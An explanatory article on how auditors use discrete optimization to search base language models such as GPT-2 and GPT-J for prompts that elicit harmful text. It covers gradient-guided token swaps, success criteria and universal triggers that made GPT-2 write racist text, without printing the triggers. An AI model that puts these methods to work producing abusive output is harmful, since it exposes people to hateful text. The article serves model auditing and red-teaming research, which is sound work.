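# Optimization objectives for eliciting harmful text from base language models

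## What it means to search a language model for harmful text

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Repeating this step produces sentences, some of which can be hateful, threatening or defamatory. An auditor testing a model for such text can write prompts by hand, collect them from existing documents or fill in templates. The auditor can also use an optimization algorithm, which repeatedly changes a prompt and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to harmful output. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) argue for this kind of search in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* because the failures that matter can be rare and counterintuitive, and people have trouble inventing prompts for them.

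An algorithm can only use "closer" if it is expressed as a number. This number is the objective, which the search tries to maximize, and it largely determines which harmful outputs the search can find.

### Tokens and probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, units of text that range from a single character to a whole word. GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues constructed this vocabulary in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) using byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and merges sequences that often occur together. Common words get their own token, while rare words are split into several.

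Call the tokens given to the model the prompt, x, and the tokens it produces after them the output, o, with o₁ the first output token, o₂ the second and so on. For any prompt the model returns one probability for each token in the vocabulary. To get the probability of a longer output, the chain rule multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it. Researchers nearly always take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

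log p(o | x) = log p(o₁ | x) + log p(o₂ | x, o₁) + … + log p(oₙ | x, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt is "The weather today is" and the output is "cold and wet". The model gives "cold" a probability of 0.2, then "and" 0.5, then "wet" 0.1, so the probability of the whole output is their product, 0.01. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −1.609, −0.693 and −2.303, which add up to −4.605. The sum is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the output. Each extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long outputs tend to score lower than short ones. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens.

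A decoding method turns a language model's probabilities into text by choosing one token at a time. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so a prompt has exactly one output. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many outputs. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses top-k sampling with k set to 10 to generate text from GPT-2.

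In the weather example, about one continuation in a hundred will begin "cold and wet" under plain sampling. Under greedy decoding, the continuation will always begin that way if each of the three tokens has the highest probability at its step, and never otherwise. We can't tell which from the total probability of 0.01 alone, because even a token with a probability of only 0.1 can be the most likely one if the rest of the probability is divided among thousands of alternatives. Jones and colleagues use the fact that an output with a total probability above one half must be the greedy output. Each token's probability must then also exceed one half, so no other token can be more likely at that step.

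### Base models, GPT-2 and GPT-J

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so it continues whatever text it receives in the style of its training data. Chatbot developers train a base model further to follow instructions and decline some requests.

GPT-2 learned from about 8 million web documents, totaling 40 gigabytes. Radford and colleagues collected them from pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three points from other users. Hugging Face, a company that hosts the model for download, warns that the collection includes a lot of unfiltered internet content. GPT-J learned from the Pile, a dataset by the research group EleutherAI that contains profanity and lewd language. In the model's documentation, *GPT-J 6B* (2021), Wang and Komatsuzaki caution that offensive output may appear without warning and recommend that a person review what the model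 writes. Models trained on such text can almost certainly produce insults, so an audit is more interesting when it finds out how readily they do so and how innocent the prompt can be.

GPT-2 and GPT-J became the usual test subjects for practical reasons. Anyone can download their weights, or parameters, which are the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior. OpenAI ended its staged release of GPT-2 by publishing the code and weights for the largest version. The search methods below need the weights to compute derivatives through the model, which an ordinary text-in, text-out service does not provide. GPT-2 comes in four sizes, which Radford and colleagues list as 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. GPT-J has about 6 billion parameters and uses the same tokenizer, so a researcher can move a prompt from one model to the other token for token.

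The amount of computation a search needs also matters. Jones and colleagues audited GPT-J and the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, running each search on a single graphics processor. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so results on them are better evidence about search methods than about the systems people now use.

### What a toxicity classifier does

Some objectives need an automatic judgment of whether a text is harmful, which a toxicity classifier can supply. The classifier is trained on comments that people labeled, and it gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment roughly as one that is rude or unreasonable and would probably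 make people leave a conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for the human labelers were looser, because a comment needed to meet only one of these two conditions, rudeness or the expected effect on readers, to be labeled toxic.

Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores on a collection of text that was half toxic and half not, a mix unlike any real body of text. The scores don't measure how severe a text is or how many labelers would agree about it, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of people would find the text toxic. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit its documentation doesn't mention, so an auditor who submits a long output may get a score for only its opening.

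Counting toxic outputs requires a threshold that turns each score into a yes or no. At a threshold of 0.7, a common choice, a text that scores 0.71 counts as toxic and one that scores 0.69 does not. Raising the threshold excludes more harmless text but also misses more harmful text. Hartmann and colleagues describe the usual choices of threshold as ad hoc and often unreported, so two audits that use the same classifier can report different rates for the same outputs.

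Even a fixed threshold does not guarantee a stable measurement, because the classifier can change. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. When researchers used a later version to rescore the unchanged prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test set, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number of prompts labeled toxic fell by 49%.

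Perspective's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The most used open alternative is Detoxify, which an auditor can download and keep using in the same version. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and they warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Jones and colleagues used a classifier from the same developers in their audits of GPT-2 and GPT-J.

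### The three objectives in one notation

Let T be a list of harmful target sentences, c(o) the score that a toxicity classifier gives an output, and φ(x, o) a score that the auditor designs for a prompt and an output together. The three objectives are then:

- Fixed-target objective: choose x to maximize the average of log p(t | x) over the sentences t in T.
- Classifier objective: choose x to maximize the expected value of c(o), where the model produces o from x.
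- Joint objective: choose x and o to maximize φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

The list T can hold one sentence or a few dozen. Wallace and colleagues used the longer kind of list to search for a universal trigger, a short token sequence meant to produce harmful text whatever follows it in the prompt. Under greedy decoding, x leads to only one output, so the expected value in the second line is that output's score.

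In the third line, φ might give a high score to a harmless prompt paired with a toxic output. A search could easily satisfy φ alone by writing any abusive sentence into o. The second term prevents this by rewarding outputs to which the model assigns high probability after x, and λ sets the weight of this term. Jones and colleagues wrote the search algorithm ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) for objectives of this form.

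### Why the search is hard

Testing every possible prompt to find the best one would take too long. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are 50,257⁶ prompts of six tokens, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need about 500 trillion years. The joint objective has even more combinations to search, because the output tokens vary too.

Searching for text is harder than attacking an image classifier because text can't be changed in small steps. Researchers can make a pixel slightly brighter, so they compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the objective fastest, and take a step that way. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called its embedding (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2). A gradient step can improve this list slightly, but the result will almost never be the embedding of an actual token.

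One could optimize the input vectors freely and round them to real tokens at the end. He and Glass tried this on a dialogue model that they had trained on technical-support chats. They searched for inputs that would make the model produce particular sentences under greedy decoding. The targets were 500 ordinary replies that the model had already produced on test data and 1,000 malicious ones that they had written. Optimizing freely in embedding space elicited 95% of the ordinary replies and 7.2% of the malicious ones. A second version optimized the vectors that select tokens, pushing each toward a single choice, and elicited 63.4% and 1.7%. When they rounded those vectors to real tokens, both rates fell to zero and the model went back to generic replies.

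The zero for ordinary replies shows that the rounded search failed to find inputs that certainly existed, since those replies had come from real inputs. He and Glass concluded that their algorithm should hold a valid token sequence at every step.

### The gradient-guided token swap

Most of the methods in this field search for text with a technique from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). *HotFlip* targeted a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them by topic. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made the classifier move a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. Finding such a letter by brute force would require running the classifier once for every possible replacement at every position. *HotFlip* instead estimated the effect of each replacement from a single forward pass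 (running the model) and a single backward pass (computing the gradient).

Later researchers carried the idea over to language models, with tokens in place of letters. In outline the loop goes like this:

1. Start from any prompt of the chosen length. Wallace and colleagues started from six copies of "a".
2. Pick a position i. Run the model forward to get the objective, then backward to get its gradient g with respect to the embedding at that position.
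3. For every token v in the vocabulary, estimate how much the objective would change if v took over position i. The estimate is the dot product (e_v − e_current) · g, where e_v is the embedding of v and e_current that of the token now in place.
4. Take the few tokens with the highest estimates, put each into the prompt in turn, and compute the true objective with a forward pass.
5. Keep the best one if it improves on the current token. Move to the next position, and go around again until nothing helps.

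The third step takes little compute. The term e_current · g is the same for every candidate, so ranking the vocabulary requires only the products e_v · g, which a single matrix multiplication computes. Wallace and colleagues found that this took less compute than one forward pass for every model they studied.

An invented example with two-number embeddings shows why the fourth step is needed. The current token is at (0.5, 0.5), where the objective is −9.0 and its gradient is (2, −1). Candidate A is at (1.0, 0.2). Its difference from the current token is (0.5, −0.3), so its estimated gain is 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3. Candidate B is at (0.6, −1.5), and its estimated gain is 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2, so B ranks first. But the estimate assumes a constant slope, and B is more than three times as far from the current token as A, far enough that the slope could have changed. The forward passes might return −9.4 for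 B and −8.1 for A. In that case A is the better choice, and choosing B from the ranking alone would have lowered the objective from −9.0 to −9.4.

The number of candidates to test depends on the available compute. He and Glass, who used nearly the same loop, tested 100 per position, about 1% of their vocabulary, and Wallace and colleagues also used 100 for GPT-2. Jones and colleagues used 32, the most they could reliably fit in memory. With six positions, testing 100 candidates at each takes roughly 600 forward passes and six backward passes per round, while testing the whole vocabulary would take about 300,000 forward passes.

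Changing one token at a time saves computation, but the loop can get stuck where only changing two tokens at once would help. The simplest remedy is to restart from different prompts. He and Glass ran ten random starts for each target and kept the best. Another remedy is beam search, which carries several partly improved prompts forward instead of one.

The loop also needs a gradient to follow. The fixed-target and joint objectives provide one because the output tokens are already specified when the model computes their probability, so the backward pass can run from that probability to the prompt. The classifier objective requires the model to choose its own output tokens first. Taking the most probable token or drawing one at random is a discrete step, and ordinary derivatives do not pass through it. Searches with that objective therefore tend to rely on trial and reward.

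Implementing the swap for GPT-2 raises one more problem, because the search chooses tokens but people type text, which the tokenizer may split differently. For example, if a swap places the token "to" directly before the token "day", the text reads "today", which the tokenizer would normally encode as one token. The model would then receive a different prompt from the one the search scored. Wallace and colleagues handled this by converting the prompt to text after each replacement and tokenizing it again. They found that the problem rarely affected the search with prompts of three to six tokens.

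## Deciding what counts as a successful find

An objective lets a search rank prompts, but the auditor also needs a success criterion, a rule for which results count as finds. This rule can affect the reported result more than the search does. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested one method on three safety-trained chat models, with 50 harmful requests each. The method succeeded in 96.0% of cases when a response only had to contain none of a list of refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when another language model graded whether the response gave a specific and convincing answer. For one of the chat models, 31 of 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English.

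Base models aren't trained to refuse, so an auditor would not count refusal phrases, but the choice of criterion matters just as much. Early work by He and Glass showed this by applying several criteria to the same models and list of malicious sentences.

### The models and the targets

He and Glass used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which preceded the transformers used in today's base models. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers that summarizes what it has read. In each of their models, one LSTM, the encoder, read a sentence, and another, the decoder, produced a reply. The decoder received only the encoder's final summary in the simpler version, but could use its summary after every input word in the attention version. Like base models, these networks learned only to predict the next word and had no safety training.

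He and Glass trained the models on three collections of conversations. Ubuntu contains chat logs in which people get help with an operating system, Switchboard contains transcripts of telephone calls on assigned topics, and OpenSubtitles contains film dialogue. People in the first two collections are generally friendly, so one wouldn't expect a model trained on them to produce abuse. OpenSubtitles contains many insults and threats.

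He and Glass wrote 200 short malicious sentences as targets and extended them to 1,000 with simple additions, such as changing "shut up" to "oh shut up" and "well shut up". A model that gives one variant a high probability will probably do the same for the others, so the 1,000 targets amount to far fewer independent tests. The targets also include both death threats and "give me a break", which the hit rates count equally despite their difference in severity.

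The search algorithm, gibbs-enum, uses gradient-guided token swaps to optimize the input for one fixed target sentence at a time. It makes up to 50 passes through the input and stops early if a full pass brings no improvement. He and Glass also adapted the objective to the criterion. Once a target word met the requirement, it contributed little to the objective, so the search concentrated on the words that still fell short.

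### The criteria

The strictest criterion was the greedy hit, which requires the model to produce the target exactly under greedy decoding. He and Glass had reason to expect few greedy hits. They had trained small models to predict the next word of a text, letter by letter, from the current word. When they ran all of the about 1.3 billion possible six-character inputs, none produced any of 500 malicious strings.

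They therefore also considered sampling. Under sampling every target has some probability, so the criterion needs a threshold, T. He and Glass set it to the average log-probability per word that the model gave to real replies in its test data. Their reasoning was that a malicious sentence should not be more likely than a proper reply. For a target t with m tokens and an input x, the criteria were:

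- Greedy hit: every token of t is the model's most probable choice at its step.
- Average hit: the average of log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) over the m tokens is above T.
- Minimum hit: the lowest of those m log-probabilities is above T.
- Average or minimum hit with a plausible input: x must also have an average log-probability above a second threshold, measured by a separate language model trained on the same conversations.

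An average can hide one very improbable word. For the Ubuntu attention model, the threshold T was −3.93, which corresponds to a probability of about 2% per word. Suppose a target has five tokens, with log-probabilities of −1 for each of the first four and −12 for the last. The average is −3.2, so the target is an average hit, even though the last token has a probability of about six in a million. The minimum is −12, so the target is not a minimum hit. He and Glass looked at the probabilities word by word and found that the unusual, malicious part of a target tended to get the low probability.

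Even a minimum hit can be very rare. If each of five tokens has a probability of 2%, the model will produce the whole sentence about three times in a billion samples. A typical real reply of that length is about as improbable, because so many replies are possible. The criterion therefore compares the probability of a malicious sentence with that of ordinary ones. An auditor who wants to know whether users will see the sentence also has to estimate how often it occurs.

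### How much the criterion changed the result

The attention models gave these hit rates on the malicious list:

| Criterion | Ubuntu | Switchboard | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy hit | 0% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Minimum hit | 16.7% | 0.1% | 29.4% |
| Average hit | 57.7% | 20.8% | 73.5% |
| Minimum hit, plausible input | 10.2% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Average hit, plausible input | 49.2% | 19.6% | 60.8% |

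An auditor could correctly report either that the Ubuntu model produced none of the malicious sentences or that more than half of them were as likely as a normal reply. The average-hit rates may be too low, because He and Glass searched for minimum hits, and a search for average hits might have found more.

OpenSubtitles has the highest rates without the plausibility requirement and is the only collection with greedy hits, as expected from its training data. But the Ubuntu model also produced hits, despite its friendly training data. More than 70% of the Ubuntu targets that were minimum hits with plausible inputs appear nowhere in the training data, even as part of a longer sentence. He and Glass give the example of a death threat. Ubuntu users often write about "killing" a process, which means stopping a program, so the model learned to give the word a high probability and could combine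 it with "you".

Switchboard is as friendly as Ubuntu but has much lower hit rates. He and Glass believe that this is because the Switchboard model's replies depend less on its input. They compared each dialogue model with a language model that was not given the previous sentence, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. Including the previous sentence lowered perplexity from 61.7 to 51.0 on Ubuntu, but only from 42.0 to 40.7 on Switchboard. A search that can change only the input has little influence on such a model's output, so a low hit rate is weak evidence about what the model might produce by chance.

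Requiring a plausible input removed about two fifths of the minimum hits on Ubuntu and two thirds on OpenSubtitles. Without this requirement, the search usually returned ungrammatical strings that no user would type. Some of the inputs found under the requirement look natural, such as a question about how to change a password, which made "what is your password" a minimum hit. But the language model's score is an imperfect test of plausibility. One Switchboard input that starts with "i i i i i think that" passed, probably because transcripts of speech contain many such repetitions. The input score is also an average, so it can hide an odd word, just as the output score can.

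The hit rate also depends heavily on the threshold. When He and Glass halved the probability required per word, the average hit rate rose from 57.7% to 79.2% on Ubuntu and from 20.8% to 45% on Switchboard. Readers can't see this effect if an auditor reports the rate for only one threshold.

The criterion also matters when developers try to repair a model, because a criterion that finds almost nothing before the repair can't show whether the repair worked. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, searched for inputs that led to malicious targets and then trained the model to make those targets less likely, until they no longer met the criterion. On Ubuntu, this lowered the minimum-hit rate from 12.6% to 2% on 500 similar targets that they had not trained against. They left out greedy hits because there were so few, and on Switchboard they used average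 hits because there were hardly any minimum hits.

### Two control lists

When a search finds no input for a target, either the search failed or no such input exists. To tell these apart, He and Glass ran gibbs-enum on 500 ordinary replies that the Ubuntu model had already produced under greedy decoding. The search found an input for 82.8% of the replies with the attention model and 65% with the simpler model, so it works but misses about a sixth to a third of the targets it should find. It may miss more of the malicious targets, since ordinary replies are probably easier to elicit.

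This control applies only to the criterion it uses. On Switchboard and OpenSubtitles, the models gave so few different replies under greedy decoding that He and Glass could not build the same list. They instead sampled replies using only words above the probability threshold, then tested whether the search could find inputs that made those replies minimum hits. With the attention models, it succeeded for 100% of them. This is good evidence that the search finds minimum hits when they exist, but Switchboard's 0% for greedy hits has no matching control.

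The other control tests whether the search can make the model produce any text at all. If it could, a malicious hit would be evidence of a powerful search but would reveal little about the model. He and Glass built 500 random strings of up to eight common words for each collection. The search couldn't elicit any of them under any criterion, even with the required probability halved. They suggest that the decoder, which works much like a language model, gives ungrammatical text too low a probability.

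The control can't separate malice from grammar, because the malicious targets are grammatical and the random strings are not. A stricter control would use harmless, grammatical sentences that would make no sense as replies. These should be about as long as the harmful targets, because short targets are much easier to reach. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tested single-token targets in larger language models, using the 75 tokens that each model already ranked as most likely to come next. With ten added prompt tokens, these targets were reachable more than 85% of the time.

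The criterion should also require the input to consist of real tokens. When He and Glass rounded their freely optimized inputs to real tokens, none of the successful inputs still produced its target reply, even though they had already been very close to single words. The small changes from rounding grew as the encoder read the sentence, and the reply changed completely. In one case, the model replied "i think you can set" instead of the target "no support for you".

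Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) give a theoretical reason to distrust such hits. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, they proved that, for almost all possible weights, someone who directly controls a GPT-style transformer's input embeddings can make it give any output. They demonstrated this on GPT-2 by finding embeddings from which its last layer gave a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model's training. If every sentence is available in this way, finding a harmful one is not evidence of anything particular to the model. The proof does not cover ordinary prompts, where the input must consist of real tokens and the model generates its output one token at a time.

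### Output probability as a substitute for greedy decoding

Success under greedy decoding is easy to interpret because anyone who enters the same prompt gets the same output, but requiring it gives the search no gradient. Jones and colleagues therefore replaced the requirement that prompt x greedily produce output o with the log p(o | x) term of the joint objective.

This works because an output with a total probability above 0.5 must be the greedy one. The total is the product of the token probabilities, none of which is above 1, so it can't exceed any of them. Every token's probability must therefore also be above 0.5. In logarithms, the condition is log p(o | x) > −0.693.

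The condition becomes harder to meet as outputs get longer. A three-token output needs a geometric mean probability of about 0.79 per token, and a ten-token output needs about 0.93. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Jones and colleagues found that greedy decoding from the prompt often produced the desired output even when its total probability was much smaller than 0.5.

A sequence that greedy decoding always produces can be rare under sampling, because even the most likely token at each step may not be very probable. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a case in which the top token has a probability of 0.45 at every step. Greedy decoding produces this sequence every time. Under sampling, the probability of a ten-token sequence is 0.45¹⁰, or about one in 2,900, and for twenty tokens it is about one in nine million.

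A higher log p(o | x) does not always mean that a prompt is closer to producing the target under greedy decoding. Suppose a target has two tokens. After one prompt, they have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, but another token has 0.55 at the second step. After a second prompt, both target tokens have a probability of 0.3 and every alternative has less. The target's overall probability is 0.36 after the first prompt and 0.09 after the second, so the search ranks the first prompt higher, although only the second produces the target greedily.

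An auditor does not need to generate text to check whether greedy decoding would produce the target. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that the auditor can run the model once on the prompt followed by the target and see whether each target token was the most probable one at its position. The same run gives the probability of every target token, so the auditor can also calculate the total, average and minimum with almost no extra computation.

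Research on memorization shows that the two kinds of criterion often disagree on base models. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models given 50 tokens from their training data would continue with the next 50. In one example, Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for 36 steps and second at the next, where greedy decoding took the wrong token and never returned to the original text. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50 tokens, which was higher than its chance of producing the greedy output.

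Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 examples from a collection of Enron emails from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling could extract up to 9.04% given enough attempts. The criterion also changed which of two models had the higher extraction rate. Pythia 1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but a lower one under sampling for every number of attempts that Hayes and colleagues compared.

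A probability criterion still needs a threshold, and researchers have chosen very different ones. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a threshold of 0.001 for the whole target as very conservative. He and Glass would count a five-token target as a minimum hit on Ubuntu if every token were exactly at their threshold, which would make the probability of the whole target more than 300,000 times smaller than 0.001. The first threshold is meant to identify memorized text and the second compares malicious replies with normal ones, but both produce a percentage called a success rate.

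The number of attempts can also distort comparisons between methods. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study of a safety-trained model in which one method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The higher figure came from selecting the best of 392 responses to each request, and the lower one from a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent attempts will include at least one harmful response about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply this objection to audits that only look for examples of harmful output, since one real example shows that the model can produce it.

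## Maximizing the likelihood of a list of harmful sentences

He and Glass searched for one malicious sentence at a time, but an auditor often wants to know whether a model will write a certain kind of text, such as racist abuse, whatever the exact wording. To test this, the auditor can replace the single sentence in the fixed-target objective with a list of examples. Wallace and colleagues did this for GPT-2, and other researchers have since reused their search with lists on other subjects.

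### From all racist text to thirty sentences

Wallace and colleagues wanted a universal trigger that would make GPT-2 write racist text. They aimed for text similar in content to a set of targets, rather than one exact sentence, because a good language model continues the user's text grammatically and no single sentence fits after every input.

Ideally, the set of targets would contain every possible racist output, and the search would average over every possible user input. Since nobody can list either, Wallace and colleagues first used racist tweets as targets and non-racist tweets as user input. Later they replaced the racist tweets with thirty racist statements they wrote themselves, averaging about ten words each, and left out the user input. They report that this worked about as well, but give no figures for the comparison.

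Leaving out the user input means the search needs much less computation. With 100 candidates at each of six positions and thirty target sentences to score per candidate, one pass through the trigger requires about 18,000 sentence scores. Pairing each target with just 100 user inputs would raise this to 1.8 million. But without user inputs, the search no longer tests whether the trigger works in front of other text, as a universal trigger must. Wallace and colleagues show a few examples in which GPT-2 produced racist text after the trigger and a harmless user input, but they don't report how often this happened.

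The trigger had six tokens, and the beam size was 1, which means no beam search. Wallace and colleagues chose these small values because they had limited access to GPUs, and they expected larger values to give better results. When they restarted their searches from random triggers, the final losses were similar, which they took as a sign that many effective triggers exist.

### What the trigger produced

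The search returned a nonsensical string of words and word fragments that includes the name of a racial group. Wallace and colleagues gave this trigger, with no user input, to the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and drew 100 samples, which they sorted by hand into four categories. They then repeated the test on the 345-million-parameter model using the same trigger.

| Label | 117M model | 345M model |
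|---|---|---|
| Explicitly racist | 63% | 58% |
| About race, but not offensive | 20% | 18% |
| Offensive, but not racist | 25% | 21% |
| Neither | 2% | 3% |
| Sum | 110% | 100% |

The shares for the smaller model add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. The main text repeats the 63% and says that 98% of the samples were about race, offensive or both, which agrees with the 2% in the last category. The mistake is therefore probably in one of the middle rows, where either the 20% should be 10% or the 25% should be 15%. Neither correction would change the headline figure.

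With only 100 samples, a share near 60% has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points, so these figures don't show that the trigger works less well on the larger model. The labels are also uncertain, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a statement is racist is highly subjective. One of their published samples from the larger model begins with a dehumanizing insult and then turns into a complaint by someone who is tired of racist abuse, a change that a single label for the whole sample can't record.

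Wallace and colleagues tested whether the name of the racial group alone explained the trigger's effect. When they gave the smaller model only that name, 2 of 100 samples were explicitly racist. When they replaced the name in the trigger with the names of other groups, they still got egregious output. The other tokens therefore clearly matter, but the test doesn't show how much the optimization contributed. Wallace and colleagues don't compare the trigger with hostile six-token prompts written by hand, and ten minutes of writing such prompts might have been enough to reach a similar rate.

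The trigger also works on models outside the GPT-2 family. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that the unchanged trigger made OPT-350M write racist and offensive text. The OpenAI Scholars blog post *universal adversarial triggers* (2020) reports that triggers found with this method also transferred to the much larger GPT-3, slightly less successfully. An auditor who can't get a model's weights may therefore be able to test it with triggers from a similar model, although a trigger's failure to transfer is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

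### The printed loss and ordinary cross-entropy

Researchers usually describe such a search as minimizing a loss, a number that gets smaller as the result improves. The standard loss for a fixed target is cross-entropy, which adds up −log p over the target's tokens. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing the target's log-likelihood. The loss that Wallace and colleagues print in their paper is different. For a trigger x, a user input u and a target sentence t, it is

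log(1 − p(t₁ | x, u)) + log(1 − p(t₂ | x, u, t₁)) + … + log(1 − p(tₙ | x, u, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)),

averaged over the targets and user inputs. Both losses fall when a target token becomes more likely, so both reward triggers that favor the targets. They differ in how much weight they give to each token.

To see the difference, take the derivative of each loss with respect to the target token's logit. A logit, z, is the raw score that a language model gives a token before converting all the scores into probabilities. The conversion, called softmax, divides eᶻ for one token by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary. The derivative of p with respect to the token's own logit is then p(1 − p), and the chain rule gives:

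- Printed loss, log(1 − p): −1/(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = −p
- Cross-entropy, −log p: −1/p × p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)

If a target token has a probability of 0.001, the gradient with respect to its logit is −0.001 for the printed loss and −0.999 for cross-entropy, so a small change in the logit changes cross-entropy 999 times as much. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient is −0.99 for the printed loss and −0.01 for cross-entropy.

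If the target is a single token, the difference doesn't affect which replacements look best. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) also derives the gradients for the other tokens' logits. Together, these results imply that the gradient of the printed loss is always the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p/(1 − p). This factor is positive and the same for every replacement's estimate, so it doesn't change their ranking.

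But thirty ten-word sentences contain at least 300 target tokens, each with its own factor. The factor is about 0.001 for a token with probability 0.001, and 99 for a token with probability 0.99. When the search adds up the gradients, the printed loss therefore gives most weight to tokens the model already predicts with confidence.

The same happens when the search computes the true loss of each candidate. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers the printed loss by 0.10, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss by 2.30, about 22 times as much. Cross-entropy falls by 4.61 in the first case and 0.009 in the second. Making improbable words more likely therefore lowers the printed loss only slightly, and in He and Glass's experiments these tended to be the malicious words. Making the second half of a common phrase nearly certain lowers it much more.

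*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) uses the same expression with a minus sign, −log(1 − p), to make a model avoid certain tokens. Its gradient vanishes at low probabilities, which suits that purpose because a token that is already improbable needs no further correction. The vanishing gradient is a problem in a search for harmful text, which starts with improbable tokens and has to make them likely.

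The search that produced the published trigger may have used a different loss from the one printed in the paper. Wallace and colleagues released their code, and according to its description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the GPT-2 part is based on Hugging Face's library. A thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Source and target vs input and labels for causal autoregressive language models*, explains that the library's language models compute cross-entropy by default when the user supplies the correct tokens. This suggests that the search minimized cross-entropy, but that is unverified, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the code before copying the printed formula.

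The search also works without the unusual loss. In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) adapted it to maximize ordinary log-likelihood and found effective triggers for GPT-2. Each search took one to two hours on a single graphics card.

### What averaging over the list rewards

An objective with several target sentences has to combine their scores. The usual choice is to average their log-likelihoods, but this can favor a prompt that produces much less of the target text than another prompt would.

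Suppose the list contains two targets of one token each. Prompt A makes one of them fairly likely and the other almost impossible, while prompt B gives both the same low probability.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Average log p | Average log(1 − p) | Chance of either target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.1 | 0.00001 | −6.91 | −0.053 | 10% |
| Prompt B | 0.002 | 0.002 | −6.21 | −0.002 | 0.4% |

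The search maximizes average log-likelihood, so it ranks B above A. But in 1,000 samples, A would produce a target about 100 times and B about four times. The printed loss, log(1 − p), ranks A above B, because the search minimizes the loss and −0.053 is lower than −0.002.

The average favors B because logarithms measure ratios. Raising a target's probability from one in a trillion to one in ten billion improves the average as much as raising it from 0.001 to 0.1, because both are hundredfold increases, even though the first target remains too improbable to appear in practice. A few very improbable sentences on the list can therefore determine which trigger scores highest, but only if their probabilities differ between triggers, since a sentence that is equally improbable after every trigger adds the same constant to each average.

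The printed loss measures the amount of target text better than cross-entropy in this example only because each target is one token long. Suppose there is instead a single target of two tokens, and one prompt gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.0001 while another gives both 0.5. The first prompt produces the whole target about once in 10,000 samples, and the second once in four. But the printed loss is −4.61 for the first and −1.39 for the second, so the search would choose the first. Cross-entropy is 9.22 for the first and 1.39 for the second, so minimizing it would correctly choose the second.

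Whether the preference for B is a fault depends on what the auditor wants to find. If the exact sentences matter, A is clearly better. But Wallace and colleagues wanted new text of the same kind, so averaging log-likelihoods is a reasonable choice. A trigger that slightly raises the likelihood of all thirty sentences is more likely to reflect what they have in common than a trigger that raises only one, which may work because of a peculiarity in that sentence's wording, such as an unusual opening.

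Some side effects are easy to control. A twenty-token sentence usually influences the score more than a five-token one, so it helps to keep the targets about equally long. After the search, the auditor can compute the probability of each target separately. If a single sentence accounts for most of the improvement, the trigger may not elicit the intended kind of text in general.

### How a list steers the output

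A prompt that makes thirty racist sentences more likely will usually also make similar sentences that aren't on the list more likely. The list therefore serves as examples of a topic and tone, and the model generates new text. This let Wallace and colleagues judge the samples by their content, without looking for the listed sentences.

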